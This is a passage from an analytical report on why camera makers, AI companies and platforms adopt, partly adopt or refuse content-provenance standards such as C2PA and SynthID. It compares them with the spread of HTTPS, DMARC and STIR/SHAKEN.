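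Camera makers can sell authenticity directly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that Leica was first, with the M11-P in October 2023. Sony charges separately for the feature. In December 2026, it offered American photographers a signing licence for $24.99 a year through its *Camera Authenticity Solution*. For another $7.99 a month, they could issue up to 30 reports showing clients how they had taken and edited a picture. Together, the two cost about $121 a year.

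Sony's service can also check that the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject and not a picture on a screen, which a signature alone cannot establish. Sony advertises this as a way for photographers to increase confidence in their work. Its price list is strong evidence of a commercial motive, though it doesn't show how many photographers pay. Charging also weakens the network benefit, because photographers who don't buy the licence leave their genuine photographs unsigned.

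Google built photo signing into the Pixel 10. In *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, Lynch and Hanna (2025) pointed out that mobile apps could reach C2PA's higher assurance level only on Android at the time, a selling point against the iPhone. The EU's marking requirement covers AI output, so it doesn't explain why Google signs ordinary photographs.

Google also gains more from adoption than a company that makes only cameras. Engadget's *Google Pixel 10 phones will narc on AI-edited images* reports that Google joined C2PA in 2024 and then built support for Content Credentials into its image search and Lens tool. Each signed Pixel photo makes checking credentials in those tools a little more useful. The same phones let people alter photographs by describing the change to an AI system, so Google has a reputational reason to show which pictures were edited this way.

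### News organisations and governments

News organisations have perhaps the strongest reason to prove that their pictures are genuine. Rao told Vanian that media companies saw deepfakes as "an existential threat to their businesses". Rao was promoting Adobe's tool at the time, but the BBC and The New York Times already had their own staff working on provenance, which makes the claim more credible.

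Broadcasters also face high costs. Kodera (2026), in the Japanese article *AI disinformation spreading in Ukraine*, described a provenance summit in Tokyo that October. The specialist programs that broadcasters use to edit news do not support Content Credentials. Many broadcasters would also need compatible archives, video servers and encoders. Kodera recommends that broadcasters demand C2PA support when they buy equipment and measure how many credentials survive their production process.

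Kodera also argues that the standard's purpose has changed from exposing fakes to proving that real footage is real. A publisher's benefit therefore depends less on what other people do. A broadcaster can sign its own footage and help viewers check it even if no forger ever marks a fake.

A government that wants to stop people from impersonating it also has a reason to adopt a provenance standard. On 6 October 2026 the UK's Government Communications service announced a trial of Content Credentials on some of its digital content, so that journalists and the public could check that the content was official. The service has no advertising income to protect. But the trial was small, and the announcement directed readers to separate tools, such as Adobe's, to check the content.

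### OpenAI and TikTok

OpenAI began adding Content Credentials to images from its DALL·E 3 model in 2024. On 19 May 2026 it announced that it had passed C2PA's conformance programme, which would help other platforms recognise its metadata. It also announced that it was adding Google's SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT, its Codex coding tool and its service for developers, and previewed a public website that checks images for both the metadata and the watermark.

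OpenAI said it wanted to help people interpret media with more confidence. The changes also fit the law closely. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires marks to be robust and interoperable, and the watermark and conformance improved both qualities. OpenAI added SynthID to audio on 31 July, two days before the requirement began to apply.

Comparing OpenAI's images with its text gives better evidence than the dates. OpenAI limited its marking of text to Europe but did not limit its image watermark this way. This suggests that OpenAI found marking images worthwhile even where no law required it, but would not have marked text without the expected penalty. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI found one worldwide system for images cheaper than a separate European one.

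Google's willingness to share SynthID also reduced OpenAI's costs, since OpenAI did not have to develop its own image watermark. But The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* pointed out that many other image tools have little incentive to follow. For a tool with no benefit of its own, no network benefit and no legal threat, the other illustrative numbers give a tipping share of 150%, which means it would stay out even if every rival adopted.

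TikTok's motives are harder to judge. On 27 July 2026, six days before Article 50 began to apply, C2PA (2026) announced that TikTok had moved from general membership to the steering committee. TikTok said people should have "context, confidence and control" over their experiences with AI. The date suggests that the law mattered. TikTok also offers AI effects, so the duty on generators may cover it. Yet no law required a committee seat, and TikTok had been labelling AI videos long before. A seat would be useful to any company that expected to depend on the standard and wanted to influence it.

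### Adoption dates beside legal dates

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and that California passed its AI Transparency Act a month later. The EU's marking duty applied two years after the AI Act came into force, so companies had plenty of time to prepare.

| Date | Adoption | Law |
|---|---|---|
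| November 2019 | Adobe announces the Content Authenticity Initiative | |
| October 2020 | Adobe previews attribution in Photoshop | |
| March 2022 | Sony joins C2PA's steering committee | |
| August 2023 | Google launches SynthID | EU rules on systemic risks start to apply to the largest platforms |
| October 2023 | Leica sells a camera with Content Credentials | |
| 2024 | OpenAI starts to mark DALL·E 3 images | |
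| May 2024 | Meta starts to label AI content more widely | |
| August 2024 | | The EU's AI Act comes into force |
| September 2024 | | California passes its AI Transparency Act |
| 2025 | Google puts Content Credentials in the Pixel 10 | China issues labelling rules |
| 19 May 2026 | OpenAI adds SynthID to images | |
| 27 July 2026 | TikTok joins C2PA's steering committee | |
| 31 July 2026 | OpenAI adds SynthID to audio | |
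| 2 August 2026 | | Article 50 starts to apply to new AI systems |
| 5 October 2026 | OpenAI extends marking to text in the EU | |
| 2 December 2026 | | The grace period for existing AI systems ends |

Adobe, Sony and Leica all acted before the AI Act came into force, so anticipation of the law explains their actions less well than OpenAI's, though companies can worry about regulation long before legislators vote on it. The cluster of announcements in summer 2026 is consistent with companies preparing for Article 50, but these events are a selection, and companies may publicise such steps more when a deadline has drawn attention to the subject.

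Platforms faced legal pressure before the AI Act. The EU's Digital Services Act required the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks and listed prominent marking of deepfakes as one possible measure. Meta's May 2024 labels are therefore not an example of what a platform does without legal pressure.

The US presidential and European Parliament elections might also explain some of the activity in 2024. If they had been the main reason, labelling should have declined afterwards. Most of the platforms that Indicator tested labelled more in March 2026 than in October 2025, which counts against this explanation, although 2026 was also an election year in the United States.

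### What labels cost platforms

The strongest evidence that labels reduce engagement comes from *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2026), which combines eight experiments with an analysis of engagement on TikTok after the platform introduced its disclosure policy. The TikTok analysis covered about 1.1 million posts from 8,650 accounts and found that disclosure reduced likes by 7 to 8%, according to Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*. The researchers traced the drop to a weaker bond between viewers and creators, partly because viewers assumed that the creators had made less effort. Doubts about the content's quality did not explain it.

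Laboratory effects can be much larger. *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, by Sørensen, describes two online experiments in which Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer showed almost 700 people posts with different labels. Labelling a post as AI-generated lowered emotional engagement by about 46 percentage points when the post appealed to feelings and 27 points when it gave practical information. Labelling it as AI-enhanced had roughly half the effect in each case.

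Wittenberg and colleagues found a different pattern with misleading pictures. Across two experiments, they showed 7,579 Americans one social media post each, with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Labels reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. But a label that said only that AI had generated the image had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post.

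These results can be consistent. Carney and colleagues studied posts by creators with whom viewers may feel a connection, whereas a fake news picture can attract attention because of its subject. The experiments also measured different things, including people's stated intention to share a post and likes on TikTok. The TikTok figure is the most useful for estimating what a platform might lose.

Even that figure implies a small loss for the whole platform. If a tenth of the posts people saw carried AI labels and each lost 7% of its likes, total likes would fall by 0.7%, or less if viewers liked other posts instead. But a creator whose posts all carried the label would lose the full 7%, and so would have much more reason to hide the use of AI or move to a platform that didn't label it. In the model, d includes only business that goes to rivals, so it may be below the illustrative value of 4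 for a large platform.

A platform may have reason to require disclosure without enforcing the rule. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models creators who can avoid AI, use it openly or conceal it, and a platform that chooses the penalty for concealment. A high penalty is most profitable under some conditions because it deters concealment, but under others the best penalty is zero because catching creators exposes more AI content to the audience's distrust. The result is theoretical and doesn't show that any particular platform reasons this way.

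Labels also have limited effects on what people believe, which reduces the reputational reward for showing them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that, in a representative sample of British adults, labels made text seem less accurate but had little effect on the other outcomes it measured. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, surveyed 1,601 Americans and found that labelled messages were about as persuasive as unlabelled ones. Both studies used written messages, so the results may not apply to fake photographs, which can look like direct evidence of an event.

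### Meta's "Made with AI" label

Meta learned in 2024 that an inaccurate label can harm a company even if it doesn't change engagement. That February, its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, recommended labeling misleading altered media after considering an altered video of President Biden. In May, Meta began adding "Made with AI" when a file contained a standard industry signal or the person posting it disclosed using AI (Meta, *Labeling AI Content*, 2025).

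Photographers soon complained that the label was appearing on real photographs. According to Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*, tests by the photography site PetaPixel showed that using a Photoshop AI tool on a "tiny speck" could trigger the label. The signal in the file was correct, because AI had changed part of the picture, but Meta mistakenly used it to label the whole picture as made with AI.

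Meta replaced the label's wording with "AI info". *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, Meta's case study for the Partnership on AI, says that the new label covers content that people made or edited with AI. The change removed a false statement but left viewers less able to tell a fabricated scene from a lightly retouched photograph.

The episode also showed that photographers could have a reason to avoid software that recorded the use of AI. A picture retouched in such software could receive the label, while one retouched in a program that recorded nothing could escape it. Wider support for the standard among platforms was a disadvantage for photographers whose software recorded the use of AI. The network benefit n can therefore be negative for some users when platforms display the information badly.

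According to Meta's figures, people rarely acted on the new label. Over 29 days in October 2024, Instagram displayed "AI info" labels more than a trillion times, and people clicked on them or took some other action about 60 million times, or roughly 0.006% of displays. Wessel, one of the researchers behind the laboratory experiments, described this percentage to Sørensen as a share of users, but Meta counted displays, and one person could account for thousands. People can also read a label without clicking on it, so the figure doesn't measure how many noticed it.

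Wessel argues that platforms deliberately make labels easy to overlook so they can meet transparency requirements without losing engagement. YouTube's conduct fits this argument only in part. In October 2024 it introduced a "Captured with a camera" notice for genuine footage but placed it in the expanded description. PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* reported that a video could qualify only if its creator used compatible tools and made no edit that broke the provenance record. In May 2026, however, YouTube announced that it would move AI labels to just below the player on standard videos and onto the picture itself on Shorts. The EU's transparency duties were due to take effect in less than three months, which may explain a change that a platform concerned only with engagement would have had little reason to make.

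## Who held back, and how to tell refusal from partial compliance

When an AI-made picture appears without a label, viewers cannot tell whether the platform's owner rejected the standard, read the mark but didn't disclose it, or overlooked a software fault. Anyone who wants more labels needs to know which happened, because public criticism might move a company that has neglected a promise but would do little when a company's engineers are already working on a fault.

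### Five kinds of shortfall

A holdout is a company that the standard needs but that has never joined or has left. A nominal member has joined but doesn't do what the standard requires. A company may also read the marks without telling its users, or try to meet the standard and fail. An outsider can test for each of these, though every test has a weakness.

| Shortfall | Test an outsider can run | What might mislead the tester |
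|---|---|---|
| Never joined | Search the coalition's member list and old announcements, then inspect files from the company's products | Companies can use C2PA's open specification without joining |
| Joined and left | Compare member lists from different dates | Press releases often name only some members |
| Joined but does not mark or show (nominal member) | Inspect a file straight from the company's generator, and post a marked file on its platform | The company may use another kind of mark |
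| Reads the marks but keeps the result internal | Post copies of a picture with and without the mark, and compare how the platform treats them | The platform may use the information where no user can see it |
| Tried and failed technically | Test files from several sources, look for a consistent error, and repeat the test after the company announces a fix | A company may be in no hurry to fix an easy fault |

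Like the levels of uptake, these tests apply to one product at a time.

Internal use is the hardest to detect. A tester could post the ChatGPT flood picture and a copy without its manifest, using several pairs of similar accounts. If the platform recommended the first version less often, it would probably be reading the metadata, even if it labelled neither. If it treated both the same, the tester would learn very little. The best evidence so far comes from Adobe's Andy Parsons, who told Indicator that some platforms use metadata internally. The Verge's *This system can sort real pictures from AI fakes* (2024) reports that the New York Times, which backed the standard, used credentials internally to authenticate photographs but didn't show readers that it had done so.

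None of these tests can establish intent, but it helps to look at what a company does after someone reports a problem. If the company learns of a cheap fix and the fault is still there a year later, it has chosen not to fix it.

### X, which left

X, then called Twitter, helped announce the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019 and write its technical white paper in 2020. It joined C2PA's steering committee on 13 May 2021 (C2PA, 2021), less than three months after the coalition was founded.

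Twitter, now X, left C2PA between March 2022 and August 2024, almost certainly after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, but the exact date is harder to establish. C2PA's *Industry Leaders Advancing Digital Media Transparency and Global Adoption of Content Provenance* (2022) still named Twitter as a committee member on 16 March 2022. C2PA (2023) left Twitter out when it named committee members in June 2023, but it also left out Arm, one of the founders, so the omission only weakly suggests that Twitter had left. The Verge reported in August 2024 that X was not a member. Digitpatrox's *If Big Tech cared about fighting AI slop*, a repost of an article The Verge published in February 2026, says the company withdrew after Musk had bought and renamed it. He renamed it in July 2023, so if the article is right, Twitter was still a member when the June list omitted it. But the article also wrongly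 calls Twitter a founder of C2PA, so its sequence of events may not be exact either.

X doesn't seem to have given a public reason. Musk even sounded friendly to the idea when Parsons raised it with him at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The Verge quotes his reply: "That sounds like a good idea, we should probably do it."

X kept working on labels after leaving C2PA. In February 2026 it was building a switch for users to disclose AI content. techyes' *X is working on 'Made with AI' labels* (2026), another repost from The Verge, suggested that X might be responding to an order from India for platforms to adopt provenance systems. Indicator's *X and Trump admin decide fact checking is good actually* reported that on 3 March, during the conflict with Iran, X announced it would suspend payments to creators who posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing the use of AI.

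X also began adding a "Made with AI" label automatically. Roboin's *Why is "Made with AI" automatically added to my X posts?* (2026) describes a test with images from services that support C2PA and services that don't. The label's appearance did not depend on whether the file had C2PA metadata. Roboin also links to a post about an internal flag in X's software whose name includes "C2PA_AI_DETECTED". The name suggests that X may read Content Credentials, or once planned to, without belonging to the coalition. By November X was testing labels that explain why its system flagged a post. Hutchinson expects the explanations to make it easier for creators to dispute the labels.

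X therefore refused membership but not labelling. In practice, other companies can't rely on X to preserve their marks, because it no longer supports the standard even in name.

### Meta, which stayed

Evidence from March 2026 suggests that Meta is a member of C2PA in name only. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reported that images and videos from meta.ai did not seem to carry Content Credentials, eighteen months after Meta joined the steering committee. In 2024, Meta told The Verge that "widespread adoption of Content Credentials" was needed to establish trust.

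Meta was still marking its output in other ways. In February 2024, Digiday reported that Meta's AI tools added a visible "Imagined with AI" notice, an invisible watermark and metadata. The metadata used the IPTC's format, which some platforms did not pick up, according to the IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*.

In summer 2026 Meta released a public detector for its own watermark, Content Seal. According to the EBU, Reuters found that the detector missed some of Meta's images once they were cropped. Meta answered that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. That is a plausible technical failure, and outsiders can retest it. But Meta chose its own watermark over SynthID, which adds another system for every platform that wants to recognise AI images.

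Meta may have added Content Credentials since March. HaystackID's *California's AI Transparency Act arrives alongside Europe's Article 50* cites a Tech Times report from 2 August that names Meta among companies using either Content Credentials or SynthID. Meta doesn't use SynthID, so if the report is correct, it uses Content Credentials. Inspecting one new file from meta.ai would largely settle this.

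When Indicator published its first audit in October 2025, Meta, Pinterest and TikTok told it on background that labelling was a work in progress. Meta also calls its labelling methodology "still evolving". This is a fair answer for labels on other companies' content, which depend on what those companies put in their files. It doesn't explain why files from Meta's own generator lacked credentials, since Meta controls that whole process and its competitors had already shown that credentials could be added.

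### Apple's separate system

In 2024 Apple did not answer The Verge's questions about supporting C2PA or something similar on the iPhone. Two years later PetaPixel apparently still treated Apple's support for Content Credentials as a possibility. *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What's Real* (gen-ai.news, 2026), a summary of PetaPixel's October article, says that "if" Apple built them into the iPhone, a vast number of people would take signed photographs without any extra effort.

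By then Apple had chosen a different approach. On 9 September 2026, it announced Apple Reference Image for the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max (Apple, 2026). When the user takes a picture in Reference mode, the camera's sensor signs the data it records. Apple's servers turn this data into a reference picture that nobody can alter. The Photos app can show this picture beside the edited version.

This avoids one of C2PA's weaknesses, its dependence on each editing program to record its changes, because a viewer can compare the reference picture with the other version by eye. Like any camera signature, though, the reference picture shows only what reached the sensor.

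Reference Image has limited reach. It is opt-in and works only on Apple's two most expensive new phones. Apple lets other developers display the reference pictures, but announced this only for its own operating systems. Regulatory requirements kept the feature out of China at launch, and iPhone owners in the EU could view reference pictures but not take them.

Apple also adopted SynthID for pictures people generate or edit with AI. It announced this in June with iOS 27, according to TechTrendsKE's *Apple Adopts SynthID to Label AI-Generated Photos in iOS 27* (2026). In September, Apple was still promising the watermark in a software update later that year, and said it would cover most edited images.

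Apple's description of these features does not mention C2PA, so the company still looks like a holdout on Content Credentials, even though it has belatedly adopted SynthID. Anyone claiming that a company "supports provenance" should therefore name the standard. Apple has not publicly explained its choice, though a company that makes the phone, its operating system and its photo app needs a shared format less than most.

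### Midjourney and xAI

Midjourney, one of the best-known image generators, comes closest to outright refusal, although the evidence is thin. In February 2024, Meta planned to label images from companies including Midjourney, according to Digiday, but it could do so reliably only if the files carried a signal it could read. HaystackID reports that on 2 August 2026, as new marking laws took effect in the EU and California, Tech Times could find neither Content Credentials nor a pixel watermark in Midjourney's output. The images might still have contained ordinary metadata or a watermark that only Midjourney can detect. Like X, Midjourney seems to have given no public explanation.

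xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and now operates under SpaceX's name, has done more. By February 2026 X was putting visible watermarks on images and videos from Grok, according to Social Media Today. xAI also set 7 November as the date for adding an invisible watermark to text from Grok. IT之家's *xAI为Grok生成的文本添加隐形水印，响应欧盟AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that xAI gave the EU's AI Act as the reason but applied the change to its developer service worldwide.

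The watermark is on by default, but SpaceXSI's developer guide, *Output Watermarking*, explains how a team's administrator can opt out. xAI attributed the change to the law, so its text watermark is poor evidence of what a purely voluntary standard can achieve.

Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports the same timing elsewhere. Some of the thirteen companies it examined in August 2026, a group that included Midjourney and Grok, had publicly committed to watermarking only once the laws applied.

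### Small apps and models anyone can run

Many image generators are small apps built on another company's model, and some models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. In both cases, it may be unclear who should keep the mark on the images.

Responsibility for signing images can disappear when a developer releases a model for people to run themselves. Black Forest Labs, which develops image models, says in *C2PA and Content Credentials in FLUX outputs* (2026) that it embeds Content Credentials in images and videos from its FLUX models. In October it released FLUX 3 Image Klein, an open-weights model that can run on a home computer's graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. The company can sign pictures made on its own servers, but it can't safely include its private key in a download, because anyone who extracted the key could sign any picture in the company's name.

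Users can skip a separate watermarking step, so a developer could instead train the watermark into the model. This makes the watermark harder to avoid, though a determined user may be able to remove it with further training.

To find out where a mark was lost, a tester can make the same picture with the developer's own service, with an app that uses the model, and with the downloaded weights. If only the developer's service marks the picture, the app's owner is responsible for the unmarked version from the app. Rijsbosch and colleagues found many apps that left pictures unmarked in their 2025 survey. When someone runs the model at home, only that user can add a mark, and the user may be trying to deceive people. No coalition can recruit that person, and a company that releases open weights can keep every promise about its own service while people still make unmarked pictures at home.

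The Verge found in 2024 that GIMP, a free image editor that volunteers maintain, did not support a shared provenance format, although some people in its community wanted it to. Calling this a refusal would be harsh, since GIMP has no large company to pay for the work.

### Nikon's revoked certificates

Nikon is hard to classify because it tried to meet the standard, but its cameras then stopped producing valid credentials. In August 2025 it released software that let its Z6III camera sign photographs. Within weeks, a photographer showed that the camera could put a valid signature on an image it had not taken. Its multiple-exposure mode combines a new shot with a picture already on the memory card, and the camera did not check whether the older picture had credentials. Nikon suspended the credential service and, in September, revoked the certificates it had issued.

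The cryptography had worked as designed, since the signature did come from the camera. The fault was in the rules that decided what the camera would sign. This was serious because a false signature gives people a specific reason to believe the image, so it can do more harm than a missing one.

Nikon had shipped a working product, but withdrew the credential feature after an outsider found a fault that others could reproduce. The withdrawal did some harm to Nikon's reputation and to photographers who had used the feature honestly. An auditor who tested a Z6III that October would have found no trustworthy credential and might have mistakenly grouped Nikon with a company that joined for publicity. If auditors had simply penalised missing credentials, Nikon would have had a reason to leave the faulty certificates in force.

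### The Munich accord

On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 technology companies signed an accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They included Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X. Midjourney did not sign. The signatories promised to work on tools such as watermarks and signed metadata, to try to detect deceptive election content on their platforms, and to tell the public what they were doing.

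The accord did not require signatories to report results in a common form or allow audits. The list of signatories therefore did not distinguish Adobe, which had spent more than four years promoting Content Credentials, from X, which had probably left C2PA by then. Most of the promises were to work towards something, so a company could claim to have kept them after almost any activity.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, reviewed the signatories' performance a year later. It criticised the lack of reporting requirements and of any way to hold companies to account. Without these, reviewers must rely mainly on what companies choose to publish, and a company that did little can publish less. Reviewers then can't easily tell whether a silent company never tried, tried and failed, or did good work and didn't describe it.

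The accord would have been much more informative if it had committed companies with generators to reporting the share of their generators' output that carried a mark, and companies with platforms to reporting the share of marked uploads that their platforms labelled. Meta and Google would have had to report both.

### Are the companies' reasons good?

Companies and their defenders explain shortfalls by citing the scale of the task, the danger of false labels, privacy and unfinished standards. These difficulties are real, but they excuse some shortfalls much better than others.

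Scale is a good reason for not finding every AI-made picture, because a platform that looks for watermarks or visual clues must run a detector on an enormous number of uploads. It is a weaker reason for not reading a signed statement that AI made a picture, since that takes far less work and platforms already open most files to resize them. Scale cannot explain why a platform that reads the statement hides it from users.

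The false-label argument is stronger. PetaPixel's *Social Media Platforms Are Trying to Prove Fake Images the Wrong Way* (2024) objected that Meta's two main platforms had marked real photographs as fake, and argued that such mistakes are themselves dangerous. X's automatic labels carry the same risk. But more precise wording would have prevented many of Meta's "Made with AI" errors, and the risk is much lower when a generator's signed record states that it made the entire image.

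Privacy is a serious objection to some provenance data. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. Her editing software supports C2PA and asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. If it adds those details to her files, the footage could expose her even though she never used AI. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* likewise treats the standard as a system for sharing data about creators as well as media.

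The filmmaker needs software that leaves out her name, or a platform that removes it. Either can be done without hiding that AI generated a picture. A platform could read the statement about AI, show a label, delete the personal details and sign a shorter record of its own. WITNESS generally supports AI transparency rules, which suggests it doesn't regard privacy as a reason to abandon marking.

As for unfinished standards, Parsons told The Verge in 2024 that the specification was "locked" and "robust", but he was promoting it, and C2PA did not start testing products until the following year. Nikon's experience shows that caution about cameras was reasonable. According to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck*, many camera makers also delayed because they were waiting for news publishers to use the credentials, while publishers were waiting for more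 cameras to support them. This is the deadlock that the tipping share describes, and it differs from refusal because a waiting company should move once enough others have.

The critics think most of this is irrelevant. Brendan Quinn, managing director of the IPTC, told Indicator that platforms have "the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" and lack only the will to make it a priority. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor, concluded that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, went further, saying the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". None of the three is neutral, since Quinn's organisation promotes metadata standards, Farid co-founded a company that sells deepfake detection, and Harris had argued for a law.

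The critics are still largely right about labels for content that already carries a readable mark. "Tomorrow" is an exaggeration, given the generators' incompatible metadata, but that problem was easy to fix. Instagram's sharp improvement between March and September 2026 also suggests that the obstacles there weren't very hard to overcome. The critics' explanation works less well for cameras, and not at all for models that people run at home.

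After Indicator's first audit, Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and researchers, asked companies with genuine technical obstacles to name them specifically so that others could help. She also asked them not to use complexity "as a shield for inaction". Her request is useful because outsiders cannot check a statement like "work in progress". If a company said that its software could not read a particular version of Content Credentials, outsiders could test the claim within a day and again after the next update.

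## Checking the pattern against website, email, phone and privacy standards

Media provenance coalitions date only from 2019, so nobody can yet tell which of today's holdouts would eventually join without a law. Four older standards have had longer to succeed or fail. HTTPS for websites, DMARC for email and STIR/SHAKEN for phone calls help people check where something came from, as Content Credentials do. The fourth, Do Not Track, instead let people ask websites not to record what they did online.

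HTTPS and DMARC spread largely because a few gatekeepers enforced them without a law. A gatekeeper is a company that controls access to something others need, such as an inbox, and can refuse or penalise those who don't follow the standard. In the model of adoption, a gatekeeper's penalty lowers the tipping share just as an expected fine does.

### HTTPS

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. Before the page loads, the site presents a certificate from an authority that has checked who controls the domain name. If the certificate is valid, the visitor knows the page came from that domain and nobody altered it on the way. Fraudsters can get valid certificates for their own sites, so HTTPS, like a Content Credential, shows where something came from but not whether the source is honest.

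Site owners once had to buy most certificates and install them by hand, though much of the benefit went to their visitors. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that opened in 2015, made certificates free and automated their renewal, and donors and sponsors covered the cost. It issued its millionth certificate in March 2016. By September 2018 it was issuing a million a day, according to figures quoted by the programmer Willison (2025).

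When Let's Encrypt started, 39% of page loads were encrypted, and the share now exceeds 95% in many parts of the world, according to its director in *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025). *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chrome's own figures rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. Firefox's figure is lower, at about 80%, but has also doubled since 2016.

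Browser makers and search engines pressured sites to adopt HTTPS. Google's search engine began to rank encrypted pages slightly higher in 2014, and Chrome later stopped giving unencrypted pages access to features such as the user's location. Decipher's *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing* (2025) dates Chrome's "Not Secure" warnings to 2018. HTTPS's share had already been climbing for several years, so the warnings can't explain all of the rise. They probably worked as well as they did because site owners could remove them for free.

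The share of encrypted connections barely changed after 2020. Many of the remaining unencrypted connections went to private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, for which certificates are hard to get. Others went to websites that immediately redirected the visitor to an encrypted page. Visitors to those sites never saw a warning, so the warnings put little pressure on the owners to fix the fault. Thompson and colleagues found that for many of these owners the change was not especially hard but "simply has not received attention".

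Google responded by announcing that Chrome would ask users for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS, starting with the version due in October 2026. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one such warning a week. Thompson and colleagues say this stricter step was possible only because HTTPS had been widely adopted. If half of all websites had still lacked it, people would have seen warnings constantly and learned to click through them.

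### DMARC

Email was designed to let senders write any address in the "From" line. SPF checks whether a message came from a server that the domain's owner has approved, and DKIM checks whether it carries the domain's signature. DMARC, a later standard, ties these checks to the address the recipient sees. It also lets the domain's owner publish an instruction for messages that fail: take no action ("none"), treat them as spam ("quarantine") or refuse them ("reject").

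A domain owner who adopts DMARC does the work and takes a risk, because a mistake in the settings can make other companies reject the owner's genuine mail. Much of the benefit goes to strangers who would otherwise have received a forged message. A bank that fraudsters often imitate has a good reason to adopt DMARC anyway, but a small shop may not.

Without outside pressure, adoption was slow. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) found DMARC on 4.6% of the top million domains in 2017. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) cites research that put the figure at about 50% by 2025. DMARC was still rare across all domains. APNIC's *The D(M)ARC side of the email reporting system* (2024) describes a scan of 280.3 million active domains that found it on 15.9 million, or about 6%. That figure may exaggerate the problem, because many of the other domains may never send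 email.

The turning point came in October 2023, when Google and Yahoo announced that bulk senders would have to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC from 2024. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within a day. Microsoft introduced a similar rule in May 2025. Google had reason to expect the rules to work. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users fell by 75% after Google began to require some form of authentication in 2022.

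The new rules had a similar effect. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* quotes Google as reporting a further 65% fall in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users. Red Sift's *2 million organizations embrace DMARC compliance* counted 2.32 million new adopters between February and December 2024, more than twice the previous year's rate. Both companies sell email security. The new adopters were only about 3% of the 72.85 million domains Red Sift tracked, but the rules applied only to bulk senders, who are a small share of domains and send a large share of mail.

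Google could impose these rules because it had much less to lose than the senders did. A retailer that can't reach Gmail users loses touch with many of its customers, while Gmail loses only that retailer's newsletters. Blocking unauthenticated mail also makes Gmail more pleasant to use.

However, senders often did only the minimum that the gatekeepers demanded, which was a DMARC policy of "none". Länge and colleagues found that 51% of the valid DMARC records among the top 100,000 domains in April 2025 gave recipients no protection. Of the 4,069 domains that added DMARC over the next eight months, 31% started with a record that neither protected recipients nor asked for reports of forged mail. The owners of these domains are much like the nominal members of a provenance coalition.

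A policy of "none" with reporting is more defensible, because it lets a domain owner find mistakes before blocking any mail. Länge and colleagues recommend it as a first step. Of the 19,625 domains at that step in April, about 11% had moved to one of the two main protective settings by December. The owners of the rest may have been cautious, or may have had no reason to continue once Gmail accepted their mail.

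No general law required companies to adopt HTTPS or DMARC, though the US government ordered its own agencies to use both in 2017.

### STIR/SHAKEN

Phone fraudsters can make a call appear to come from a bank's number. Under STIR/SHAKEN, the carrier where the call starts signs the caller's number and grades how much it knows about the caller. A grade of A means the carrier knows its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number. B means it knows the customer but has not verified that link, and C usually means the call entered its network from elsewhere. The receiving carrier checks the signature and can use the grade to decide whether to block the call or warn the customer.

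The carrier that signs a call pays for the system, but most of the benefit goes to people who answer calls on other networks. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, estimated that reducing wasted time and nuisance alone would be worth more than $3 billion a year. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor; Implementation of TRACED Act* (2020) points out that signing has little value if the receiving carrier doesn't check the signature.

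In November 2018 the FCC's chairman urged the major carriers to adopt the system by the end of 2019. In June 2019 the FCC proposed to make it compulsory if they didn't, so the carriers were acting under a legal threat even while adoption was voluntary. By the deadline AT&T, Comcast, Verizon and four others had upgraded their networks, but they exchanged few signed calls. Comcast could verify only about 14% of the calls that reached its residential customers from other carriers. Verizon signed less than half of its traffic to one partner and less than 5% to three others. Verizon told the FCC that this was "a classic collectivity challenge" that the industry might not be able to solve alone.

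Some of the carriers' delay came from missing infrastructure rather than unwillingness, because the system's administrator did not approve the first certificate authorities until December 2019, the month of the deadline. That doesn't explain why CenturyLink, TDS and Google had made only limited progress on their own networks. Congress passed the TRACED Act that December, and the FCC gave carriers until 30 June 2021 to sign and verify calls on the internet-based parts of their networks.

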